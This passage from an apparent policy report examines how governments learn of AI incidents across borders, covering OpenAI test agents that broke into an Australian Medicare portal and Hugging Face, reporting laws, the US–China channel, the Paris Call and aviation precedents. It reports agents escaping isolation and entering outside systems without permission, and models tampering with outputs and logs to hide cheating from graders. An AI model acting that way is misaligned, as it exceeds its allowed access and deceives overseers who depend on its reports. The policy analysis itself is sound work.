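The middle stage was probably the most dangerous. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew that a government server would accept instructions from strangers, and the server's owner did not. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if that figure is only roughly right, 29 days was far too long to leave the owner uninformed.

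### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said OpenAI had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A company spokesperson had earlier attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to warn people even with partial information.

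The explanation has some merit because the search was huge. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was going through about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Warning everyone about every suspicious log entry would also raise many false alarms.

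But OpenAI had moved much faster in July. It told JFrog about a flaw within a day of finding its software compromised, and told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when its own investigation had barely begun. It had practical reasons to hurry in the Hugging Face case, because it needed help to cancel stolen credentials and Hugging Face had already gone public. Nobody was looking for the intruder in the Medicare portal, so OpenAI was under no outside pressure to report it quickly. I expect other developers to behave similarly, which is the best argument for a legal deadline.

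Hugging Face's disclosures show that an early report can be useful even if it is incomplete. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a first notice on 16 July that reported limited access to internal data, a much fuller account on 27 July, and a correction on 30 July about which third parties were involved. The EU's procedure for reporting cyberattacks is staged in much the same way.

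OpenAI's count of the organisations affected changed even more. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four outside services linked to the Hugging Face attack, plus a few from other tests. By early October it had notified over 100 organisations. An authority that treated the July statement as final would have badly underestimated how many organisations were affected.

OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately. It has also promised to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Under questioning, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in if OpenAI had not reported it. A host authority that punishes late reports harshly but doesn't require companies to search their records therefore gives them a reason not to look for incidents.

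### Anthropic and Google

Other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three organisations, during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic made this public on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement and at least three months after the earliest of these tests. The press covered it the next day, so in this case the news came from the developer. OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

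Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article that relays Reuters reporting. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but at least one of Anthropic's tests took place earlier. It is unclear whether any authority heard about the Anthropic or Google incidents before the public did.

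At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it did find any, it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Australia can't check the search result or enforce the commitment to report.

### The Medicare case under three sets of rules

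The table applies the Californian, New York and EU reporting rules to the Medicare break-in. It uses 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the incident, and shows when a report would have been due if the incident had been reportable.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the rule in force in August 2026? | Yes | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, but it largely exempts unreleased research models such as this one |
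| Does the event meet the definition? | No, because nobody died or was injured and no catastrophic risk came about | No, for the same reason | Probably not, because there was no serious harm |
| When does the clock start? | On discovery | When the developer reasonably believes an incident happened | When the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved |
| When would a report have been due? | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August as a serious cybersecurity breach, or 27 August as another serious harm |
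| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
| Does Australia hear of it? | No, the law does not list foreign authorities among those who may receive reports | Only if the office chooses to pass it on | Not as of right, and confidential details would need a signed arrangement |

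OpenAI therefore seems to have had no duty under any of these rules to tell anyone about the break-in. The EU's definition comes closest to covering it, since a lawyer might try to stretch the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches to include an agent breaking into someone else's server. But the exemption for unreleased models means the question would probably never arise. That exemption depends on the model rather than the victim, so it would probably have applied even if the agent had broken into a French health portal.

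Widening the definitions would help only partly. If they had covered the event, every reporting deadline would have passed at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU, who would not have had to forward it to the Australian government, and the flaw in the Medicare server would have stayed open in the meantime.

The Hugging Face attack fits the Californian definition better, because California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI reported that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. But it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, which its lawyers would cite to argue that the law did not apply. If the law did apply, it required OpenAI to report the attack by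 4 August, two weeks after the company had disclosed it publicly.

To cover the Medicare case, a shared standard would have to do three things these rules don't: count unauthorised access to an outside system as an incident even if the damage is slight, apply to unreleased models, and require the developer to tell the authority of the country where that system is. The objection is that authorities would receive too many reports. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, most authorities have few AI specialists, and Australia's staff rated the Medicare incident as low impact. The narrow definitions that the Frontier Model Forum prefers would keep such cases out of the official count. But the first notice could just name the system, the flaw and someone to call, and authorities could ask for full reports only on the serious cases.

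### What Australia and other governments did next

Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation in September. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory security and safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI institute would carry out the checks.

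None of this is law yet. The review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Legislation is likely in 2027, and the length of the deadline is still unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome a reporting duty, but this commits them to little while the deadline and definitions are unwritten.

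Australia's plan addresses the incentive to stay quiet. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The national standards due by the end of 2026 would also set out how to notify the government, so that future warnings do not go to a tip-off inbox.

Criminal law has so far played no part. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but it is unclear who, if anyone, committed the offence when an agent broke in without instructions. The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would probably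 not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the break-in to happen.

Australia's main complaint was that someone else had kept information from it, but its government has kept the review's findings secret, apparently for national security reasons. Other states can copy the review's recommendations but can't learn from the evidence behind them unless Australia shares it privately.

Some Australian agencies have called for the country to let developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models locally, so that the government can gain "access and influence" over leading systems. In effect, they want Australia to acquire some of the powers of a home authority. This might work for a rich country with room for data centres, but most host states could not do the same. Even in Australia, officials would gain access only to the models that companies chose to train there.

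On 11 September, the day Services Australia first saw OpenAI's email, the European Commission had already raised the possibility of recalling models. The White House Accord followed on 29 September, five days after Albanese's announcement. The Accord's internal controls and audits don't entitle foreign governments to a warning, so governments that wanted one had to negotiate it with each other.

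## Agreements of autumn 2026: the US–China incident channel, the Paris Call and Singapore's pilot

Between September and November 2026, governments tried several ways of getting such warnings. The United States and China agreed to open a direct line for AI incidents. Norway and Finland persuaded about thirty governments to sign a call for common standards, and Singapore proposed that interested countries try shared incident reporting. France brought a smaller group of governments together with ten AI companies. All of these arrangements are voluntary, and there is no sign that any of them had carried a warning by late November.

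### One sentence from each government

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the US–China channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal, which removed an obvious reason for Beijing to refuse. The channel would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to it at a summit in Washington, and each government had published its own account.

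| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

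The US and Chinese governments describe the channel very briefly and in almost the same words. The American wording comes from Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list.

The disagreement over the name is probably harmless. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting it.

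The agreement's omissions matter more than its terms. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The published wording also names no office at either end and sets no time limit. The two governments agreed to set up a line without committing to use it.

Trump's remarks suggest he would use the channel sparingly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him the day after the summit as saying "I'm not looking to open it up," referring to American technology, which he believes is at least a year ahead of China's. But a useful warning need not reveal how a model works. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would mainly need to know which system it had entered, when, and which internet addresses to block.

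The channel was slow to start. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Days later, VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the alert mechanism was not yet operating and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can convey a warning only if the officials know each other, can be reached in time and understand what they are told.

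### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Relations had been tense in the days before, when the United States and nine partners announced the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains and the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips.

The meeting produced two announcements about AI, both from the American side and neither with a published text. In the first, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions"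 and once as covering every "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

China's version was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". He may have meant weapons, commercial models or both. The statement he and President Biden made in November 2024 was narrower, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

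In the second announcement, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that China promised an "action plan" in its account of the meeting, and that the White House had not published its own account by 20 November. It is unclear whether the incident channel had opened by then.

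At the same summit, Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He may not see a contradiction, because the United States can choose its own terms in a bargain with Xi but not in a framework with thirty members. If that is his view, the US–China talks are unlikely to grow into a wider agreement, and other countries will have to ask one of the two governments to pass warnings on. The leaders' next chance to fill in the details is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

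### Why earlier crisis lines went unanswered

The record of earlier US–China crisis lines is a better guide to the new channel than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it. The United States and China agreed on a direct link between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2015 they added a hotline for cybercrime cases, as part of ministerial talks that lapsed within a few years as relations worsened.

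These lines have tended to fail when the two countries most needed them. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, complained that the existing hotlines rang in empty rooms. On 4 February 2023, the day an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. It later said the American action had not created the "proper atmosphere" for talking.

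Much of this account comes from American officials. Some Chinese analysts counter that crisis lines mainly help the United States, because they make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China. In 2023, at least, the equipment worked and China chose not to answer, so better technology wouldn't have helped.

An AI incident could be easier to discuss than one involving a spy plane. If nobody ordered the attack, the side whose AI agent carried it out has a strong reason to say so quickly, before the victim takes it for an act of war. The victim has a reason to listen because it wants the attack to stop. But the first call might well come from a government that refuses to believe the attack was an accident, and either side can ignore the hotline to show displeasure over chips or Taiwan.

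Two cheap measures would help. The first is to use the channel routinely. Operators on the Washington–Moscow link exchange test messages every hour, so silence from one side alerts the other. The second is to put technical staff at both ends, so that they can send an internet address for blocking without a minister's approval. A government that did not want to answer would then have to order staff who speak to their counterparts every day not to reply.

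The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Someone should decide in advance which line to use when an AI agent of unknown origin is found in a military network.

### A line with nothing to say

Even if both governments answer the channel, they can only share what they know. Suppose Kestrel, the developer from the earlier examples, is American, and its agent breaks into a hospital system in China during an internal test. A warning reaches the hospital through the channel only if Kestrel notices the break-in and tells the federal government, a US official decides the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, and someone in Beijing passes the warning on.

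The Medicare case shows how long the first two stages could take. If that portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, 83 days would have passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email. Washington could have warned Beijing during that time only if OpenAI had told American officials, which it had no clear duty to do.

The channel might therefore be more useful for questions than for warnings. A Chinese hospital that found an intruding agent in its systems could ask, through Beijing, whether the agent was American, and Washington could ask a handful of developers the same day. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server, and such a question might have identified the agents days earlier. But the exchange would still depend on companies answering their own government truthfully and on Beijing being willing to admit the intrusion.

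### Thirty governments without the two powers

On 21 September, the day after Bessent's proposal, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a call for control of frontier models. Leaders or representatives of 21 countries signed at first, and those of nine more followed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign.

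The Paris Call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before release, and for enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Only a government can make testing mandatory. The signatories could do this in their own markets, but the published summary of the call includes no promise to do so.

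Støre and Stubb hosted a follow-up meeting by video on 28 October. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that 22 countries and the European Commission attended. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an AI incident reporting pilot, the most concrete plan of the autumn. Interested countries would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and find out what goes wrong in practice, before considering a wider framework.

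Wong wanted the pilot to include near misses. He pointed out that most knowledge about frontier-model safety comes from developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures. These failures may fall below every legal reporting threshold. He compared the proposal to aviation, where pilots and airlines report near misses so that others can learn from them.

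Such a pilot would let host authorities act without American cooperation. Each would share evidence of damaged systems, strange traffic and user complaints from its own territory. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of contact with its agents, and ten countries comparing logs might have noticed that the same agent had reached organisations in more than one of them. They could not have found the Medicare break-in this way, because nobody in Australia had noticed it. Australian staff had confirmed the flaw by 15 September, and a confidential notice then could have prompted other governments to check their own health portals nine days before the public announcement.

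### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, published on 9 November, is the only one of these agreements that companies signed. Canadian news reports differ on who signed it. BetaKit lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also names Japan and Microsoft. The Call remains open to new signatures, which may explain part of the difference. According to BetaKit, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

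| | What governments would do | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Open a line for AI incidents; exchange views on risks and benefits | Nothing; they are not parties |
| Norwegian–Finnish call | Coordinate standards; share reports of serious incidents; widen access to expertise | Test models before release; admit independent evaluators (companies did not sign) |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | Agree on incident categories; exchange reports securely | Share failures and near misses, if they wish |
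| Paris Call | Write laws that give companies "certainty" and protect citizens after large-scale damage | Permit some independent testing; give early warnings; shut systems down when things go wrong |

Under the Paris Call, governments and companies also commit to working on a common framework for managing risk and a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format. A small country that cannot test models itself could at least use the repository to compare what two developers say about the same danger, which is hard when each company writes its safety documents in its own way.

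The boldest item is the companies' promise to switch off a model if necessary to stop harm from spreading. In June, by contrast, other countries had lost access to two Anthropic models because of an American order that did not concern their safety. The press accounts give no threshold for a shutdown and name nobody who could demand one, so the decision apparently stays with the company. The promise also cannot cover models whose weights are public, and Mistral, one of the signatories, has published several.

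"Early warning" has the same weakness. The Call covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which would probably include both of the summer's OpenAI break-ins. Neither BetaKit nor Global News mentions a deadline, a named recipient or a penalty for failing to report. OpenAI could have signed this text in June and still explained its August silence as it did, by saying it wanted to understand the facts first. A text that required a first notice within 24 hours of suspicion would have ruled out that explanation.

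### What the OECD could supply

Wong said that any new work should build on what exists instead of duplicating it. The obvious foundation for shared categories is the OECD's work on AI incidents, which has been under way for several years.

The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property or the environment. Most near misses would be hazards, so the OECD already has a term for the cases that California's law and the EU's AI Act leave out. The Medicare break-in would probably also be a hazard if, as OpenAI says, its agent reached no patient records.

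In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The template's 29 criteria include what happened, who was harmed and how badly, and what kind of system was involved. Each country keeps its own law and decides who must report.

The template is better suited to learning from an incident afterwards than to handling an emergency. It had to cover every kind of AI, including hiring software and chatbots, so much of it would be irrelevant while an AI agent was moving through hospital networks. A first warning needs only a few basic facts, and Singapore's pilot could collect those first and the full template later.

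The OECD's other system covers companies' general practices. It grew out of the Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Developers voluntarily answer a standard set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. An authority could use the answers to learn how a developer says it handles incidents, but not to find out that an incident has happened.

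The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, would like to go further. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, he said coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important infrastructure to build now for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He suggested the common framework could become an international AI incident response centre. The meeting left open what legal authority such a centre would have and who would run it. Even without much authority, a modest version could keep an up-to-date list of contacts in each country, staff a desk around the clock, and look for patterns in the reports it received.

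China is not a member of the OECD, so a centre at the OECD would have trouble reaching the developers that American officials worry about most. An arrangement with the new US–China channel would partly solve this problem, if the two governments allowed it. A centre that nobody is obliged to inform may also receive little information.

### Which incidents should cross a border

Whoever runs a channel, a pilot or a centre has to decide what belongs in it. If the threshold is too high, warnings come after the damage. If it is too low, duty officers stop reading. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* breaks this decision into eight checks:

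1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Is the event in scope? (Military use, for example, is not.)
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control? If so, escalate immediately, before anyone confirms harm.
4. Should officials assess the event alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
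6. Would several countries have to coordinate to contain it?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country affected?
8. If nothing happened in the end, did it reveal a risk that other developers or countries share? If so, send an alert.

The framework is easier to judge with real events. The table applies it to three from 2026, and the answers are estimates.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal | Grok's sexual images |
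|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for immediate escalation? | Yes, the agents had escaped OpenAI's attempt to isolate them | Unclear, because "losing control" could mean several things | No |
| Severity of a single event | Moderate | Low, by Australia's own rating | Serious for the victim, small in scale |
| Severity as part of a pattern | Higher, given the earlier escapes | Higher, with over 100 organisations notified | High |
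| Likely result | Immediate escalation | An alert, or escalation as a pattern | Escalation as a pattern |

Two of the three cases become international only when someone adds up many small events. Australia saw one portal with a minor flaw. Only OpenAI could have seen the whole pattern, and it was still searching its records in October. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which the project compared with its own checks, are weak here because their triggers apply to single incidents.

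The project found two other designs that make authorities miss incidents. One is to wait for confirmed harm, even though a developer that detects a theft of model weights often cannot see what the thief does next. The other is to tie the threshold to a legal test that engineers cannot easily apply under time pressure, such as whether an event breaches EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The project suggests agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and running tabletop exercises with officials, based on real incidents, to find the hard cases.

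Some harms leave no evidence with any AI developer. Journalists and national intelligence services, not AI companies, detected some of the state-run influence campaigns that the project studied. A system that collects reports only from developers will miss such harms, which supports Wong's plan to collect reports from users as well.

Excluding military use is sensible for most countries but awkward for the United States and China. In the first hours of an intrusion, neither government may know whether the cause is a military operation, a criminal or a runaway test. The channel exists because of that uncertainty. If officials had to establish that an event was civilian before using it, they would often call too late.

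The three grounds for immediate escalation would make a reasonable first list for the US–China channel, because neither government wants terrorists to get a biological weapon or an agent to escape its developer. Theft of weights fits less well, because the victim's government would probably suspect the other one and would not want to reveal what it had noticed. A channel limited at first to loss of control would be more likely to work, provided the two sides defined the term. They could start by applying it to any case where an agent has entered an outside system without permission and its developer cannot yet say that the agent has stopped.

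### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Wong argues for starting small because countries regulate AI differently and negotiating an "elaborate new international architecture" would take years. A few willing states can test categories now, and others can join if the results are useful. Mistakes would also be easier to correct in a pilot than in law, for example if half the participants put the same break-in in different categories. Companies may describe near misses more candidly when they risk no penalty.

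Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." He cited the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier and had not told the police. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, similarly said in New Delhi that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them.

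The record of 2026 mostly supports them about developers, because OpenAI was slow to disclose the break-in that nobody else had noticed. A promise to give early warnings changes that only if breaking it has consequences. It might have consequences in California if OpenAI or Anthropic copied its Paris commitments into its published safety framework.

Voluntary cooperation may be enough for governments to share information with each other, but obtaining that information from developers takes a law. Officials in Singapore and Oslo do not need the threat of fines to tell each other about an attack that might reach both countries, though they do need secure systems and permission to share. In September, Australia at first wanted to keep its break-in quiet, and it would have accepted a confidential exchange more easily than a public one.

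Participants in Singapore's pilot could benefit from a mandatory reporting law without each having to pass one. Australia signed the Norwegian–Finnish call and is considering a reporting duty for developers, probably from 2027. If it passes that law and joins the pilot, a report that OpenAI must file in Australia could warn officials in Kenya or Canada, where no such duty exists. Australia would have to include permission to share reports with foreign authorities in the law from the start, which California did not do.

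## Aviation: national licences, audits of states and a proposal to copy them for AI

Lawrence Wong compared Singapore's reporting pilot to aviation, and in September 2026 the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may one day need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Aviation already has all the parts that a shared AI standard would need: common rules, national authorities that enforce them, recognition of each other's certificates, audits of states, and penalties for states that fail. But this system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US authority approved the plane, other authorities relied heavily on its work, and 346 people died in two crashes.

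### How one state's certificate becomes valid in another

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for post-war flying. The United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted an open market for airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay in favour of exploring an "ICAO for AI", the delegates never really settled the dispute and left landing rights to bilateral deals. But their technical subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states.

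The Convention connects an international standard to a particular aircraft in five steps:

1. ICAO's Council, a group of states that the members elect, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law.
3. National authorities issue the certificates. One state approves the aircraft's design, the state of registration certifies each aircraft, and the airline's home state licenses the airline.
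4. Under Article 33, other states must recognise the certificates of aircraft and crews if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.
5. Under Article 38, a state whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO, which tells all the other members.

Trager and colleagues point out that China's aviation law accepts foreign certificates on almost the same terms as Article 33, and that the EU has a similar rule. Rivals can evidently recognise each other's certificates when they have agreed on a minimum standard.

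The right to file differences lets a state stay in the system without pretending to comply with every rule. If a country's medical checks for pilots fall short of the standard, it has to say so, and other countries can then refuse those pilots. States often file late or not at all, which weakens the system, but an AI agreement could still easily adopt the same rule. If Kestrel's home state did not require independent testing, it would have to declare that, and a host authority would know that Kestrel's certificate did not require it.

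Article 33 does not require a state to accept a new aircraft design for its own register. The largest authorities handle this acceptance through bilateral agreements. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines selected features of an American design and relies on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the rest.

### What ICAO's auditors measure

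Since 1999, ICAO has audited how its member states oversee aviation safety. It audits governments and leaves airlines to national authorities. Five of the eight elements it examines concern whether the state has set up a working system, with laws, detailed regulations, an authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern whether the state uses that system to license operators, inspect them and fix safety problems.

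The auditors ask the state several hundred questions, and ICAO publishes the percentage answered satisfactorily as the state's "effective implementation" score. A state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 70%, close to the world average.

The score measures a government's ability to oversee aviation, so a country with a low score can have an excellent airline. The score can also be years old. Because every question counts equally, a state can score well despite one dangerous gap. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, a "significant safety concern", when a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, aircraft, airports or air navigation services properly.

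No AI body does anything comparable yet. The World Internet Conference bases its country ratings on public searches, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows how little these ratings can reveal about enforcement. One indicator for mutual recognition depends only on whether a country's accreditation body has signed a general international arrangement covering laboratories and certifiers of all kinds. A country could meet it without having inspected a single AI developer.

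ICAO also helps states that do badly in its audits. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. But ICAO can't fine a government or ground its airlines.

### Penalties come from the large markets

The United States and the EU impose the penalties that ICAO lacks. The FAA rates other countries' aviation authorities as Category 1 if they meet ICAO standards and Category 2 if they do not. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply for new routes to the United States. If the FAA moves a country to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing US services, under extra checks, but cannot add any. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023.

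The EU's air safety list, which began in 2006, is harsher. The European Commission can ban one airline, or every airline that a particular state has certified, from all EU member states. Experts from the member states advise the Commission on each update.

Indonesia went through all three systems. In 2007 the FAA moved it to Category 2 and the EU banned all its airlines. The EU readmitted a few of them in 2009, but Indonesia's ICAO score was still only about 45% in 2014. The FAA restored Category 1 in 2016, the ICAO score had risen to about 80% by 2017, and the EU lifted its last bans in 2018. The penalties probably gave Indonesia a strong reason to improve, but the improvement took about a decade, and the country's booming air travel market would have given it another reason.

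Other states can impose narrower penalties without judging a country's whole aviation system. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

These penalties are more effective when the state imposing them has a large market. The United States can freeze Mexican airlines' expansion with little harm to itself, but Mexico would hurt its own tourism if it did the same to American airlines. Host states would face the same imbalance if they tried to penalise the United States over AI.

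### Accidents and near misses

Under the Chicago Convention, the state where an accident happens leads the investigation. ICAO's rules require it to notify the states that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft as quickly as possible, and each may send a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, a US-based non-profit, told The Straits Times that the purpose of an investigation is to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, not to assign blame.

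In the Kestrel example, when Kestrel's agent broke into the hospital in state C, the authority in C had the least information and the fewest powers. Under an aviation-style rule, C would lead the investigation, and experts from state A would join it and provide the test results and logs. C would still have no power over Kestrel, but it would no longer have to depend on the company's own account.

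Aviation has separate channels for reporting near misses. EU law requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours. The United States also has a voluntary scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares reports. The FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

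Regroup Playbook recommends a similar approach for AI, with penalties only for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime. It somewhat overstates the protection in aviation, since courts in some countries have obtained investigators' material. But the basic idea is sound. Before the Hugging Face attack, a neutral body could have passed on the early signs that OpenAI missed, without opening a penalty case.

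Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so an anonymous report reveals little about its author. But only a few companies train frontier models, and a detailed account of an escape would probably identify the developer and perhaps the team. An AI scheme would therefore need to rely more on legal protection for the people and companies that report.

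### The 737 MAX: one approval, two crashes

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA accepted it the same month. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA let authorised Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

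On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA issued instructions on how pilots should respond. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators abroad received the instructions, but the estimate became public only at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

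On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. This time, other authorities acted without waiting for the FAA.

| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds its 96 aircraft; Indonesia follows nine hours later; the FAA affirms that the MAX is safe to fly |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, India, Britain, the EU and many others ground or ban it; Canada's transport minister says he would still fly on it |
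| 13 March | Canada bans it after receiving new information; the United States follows later that day |
| 14 March | Japan, Russia, Mexico and others follow |
| 18 March | All 387 aircraft in service worldwide are on the ground |

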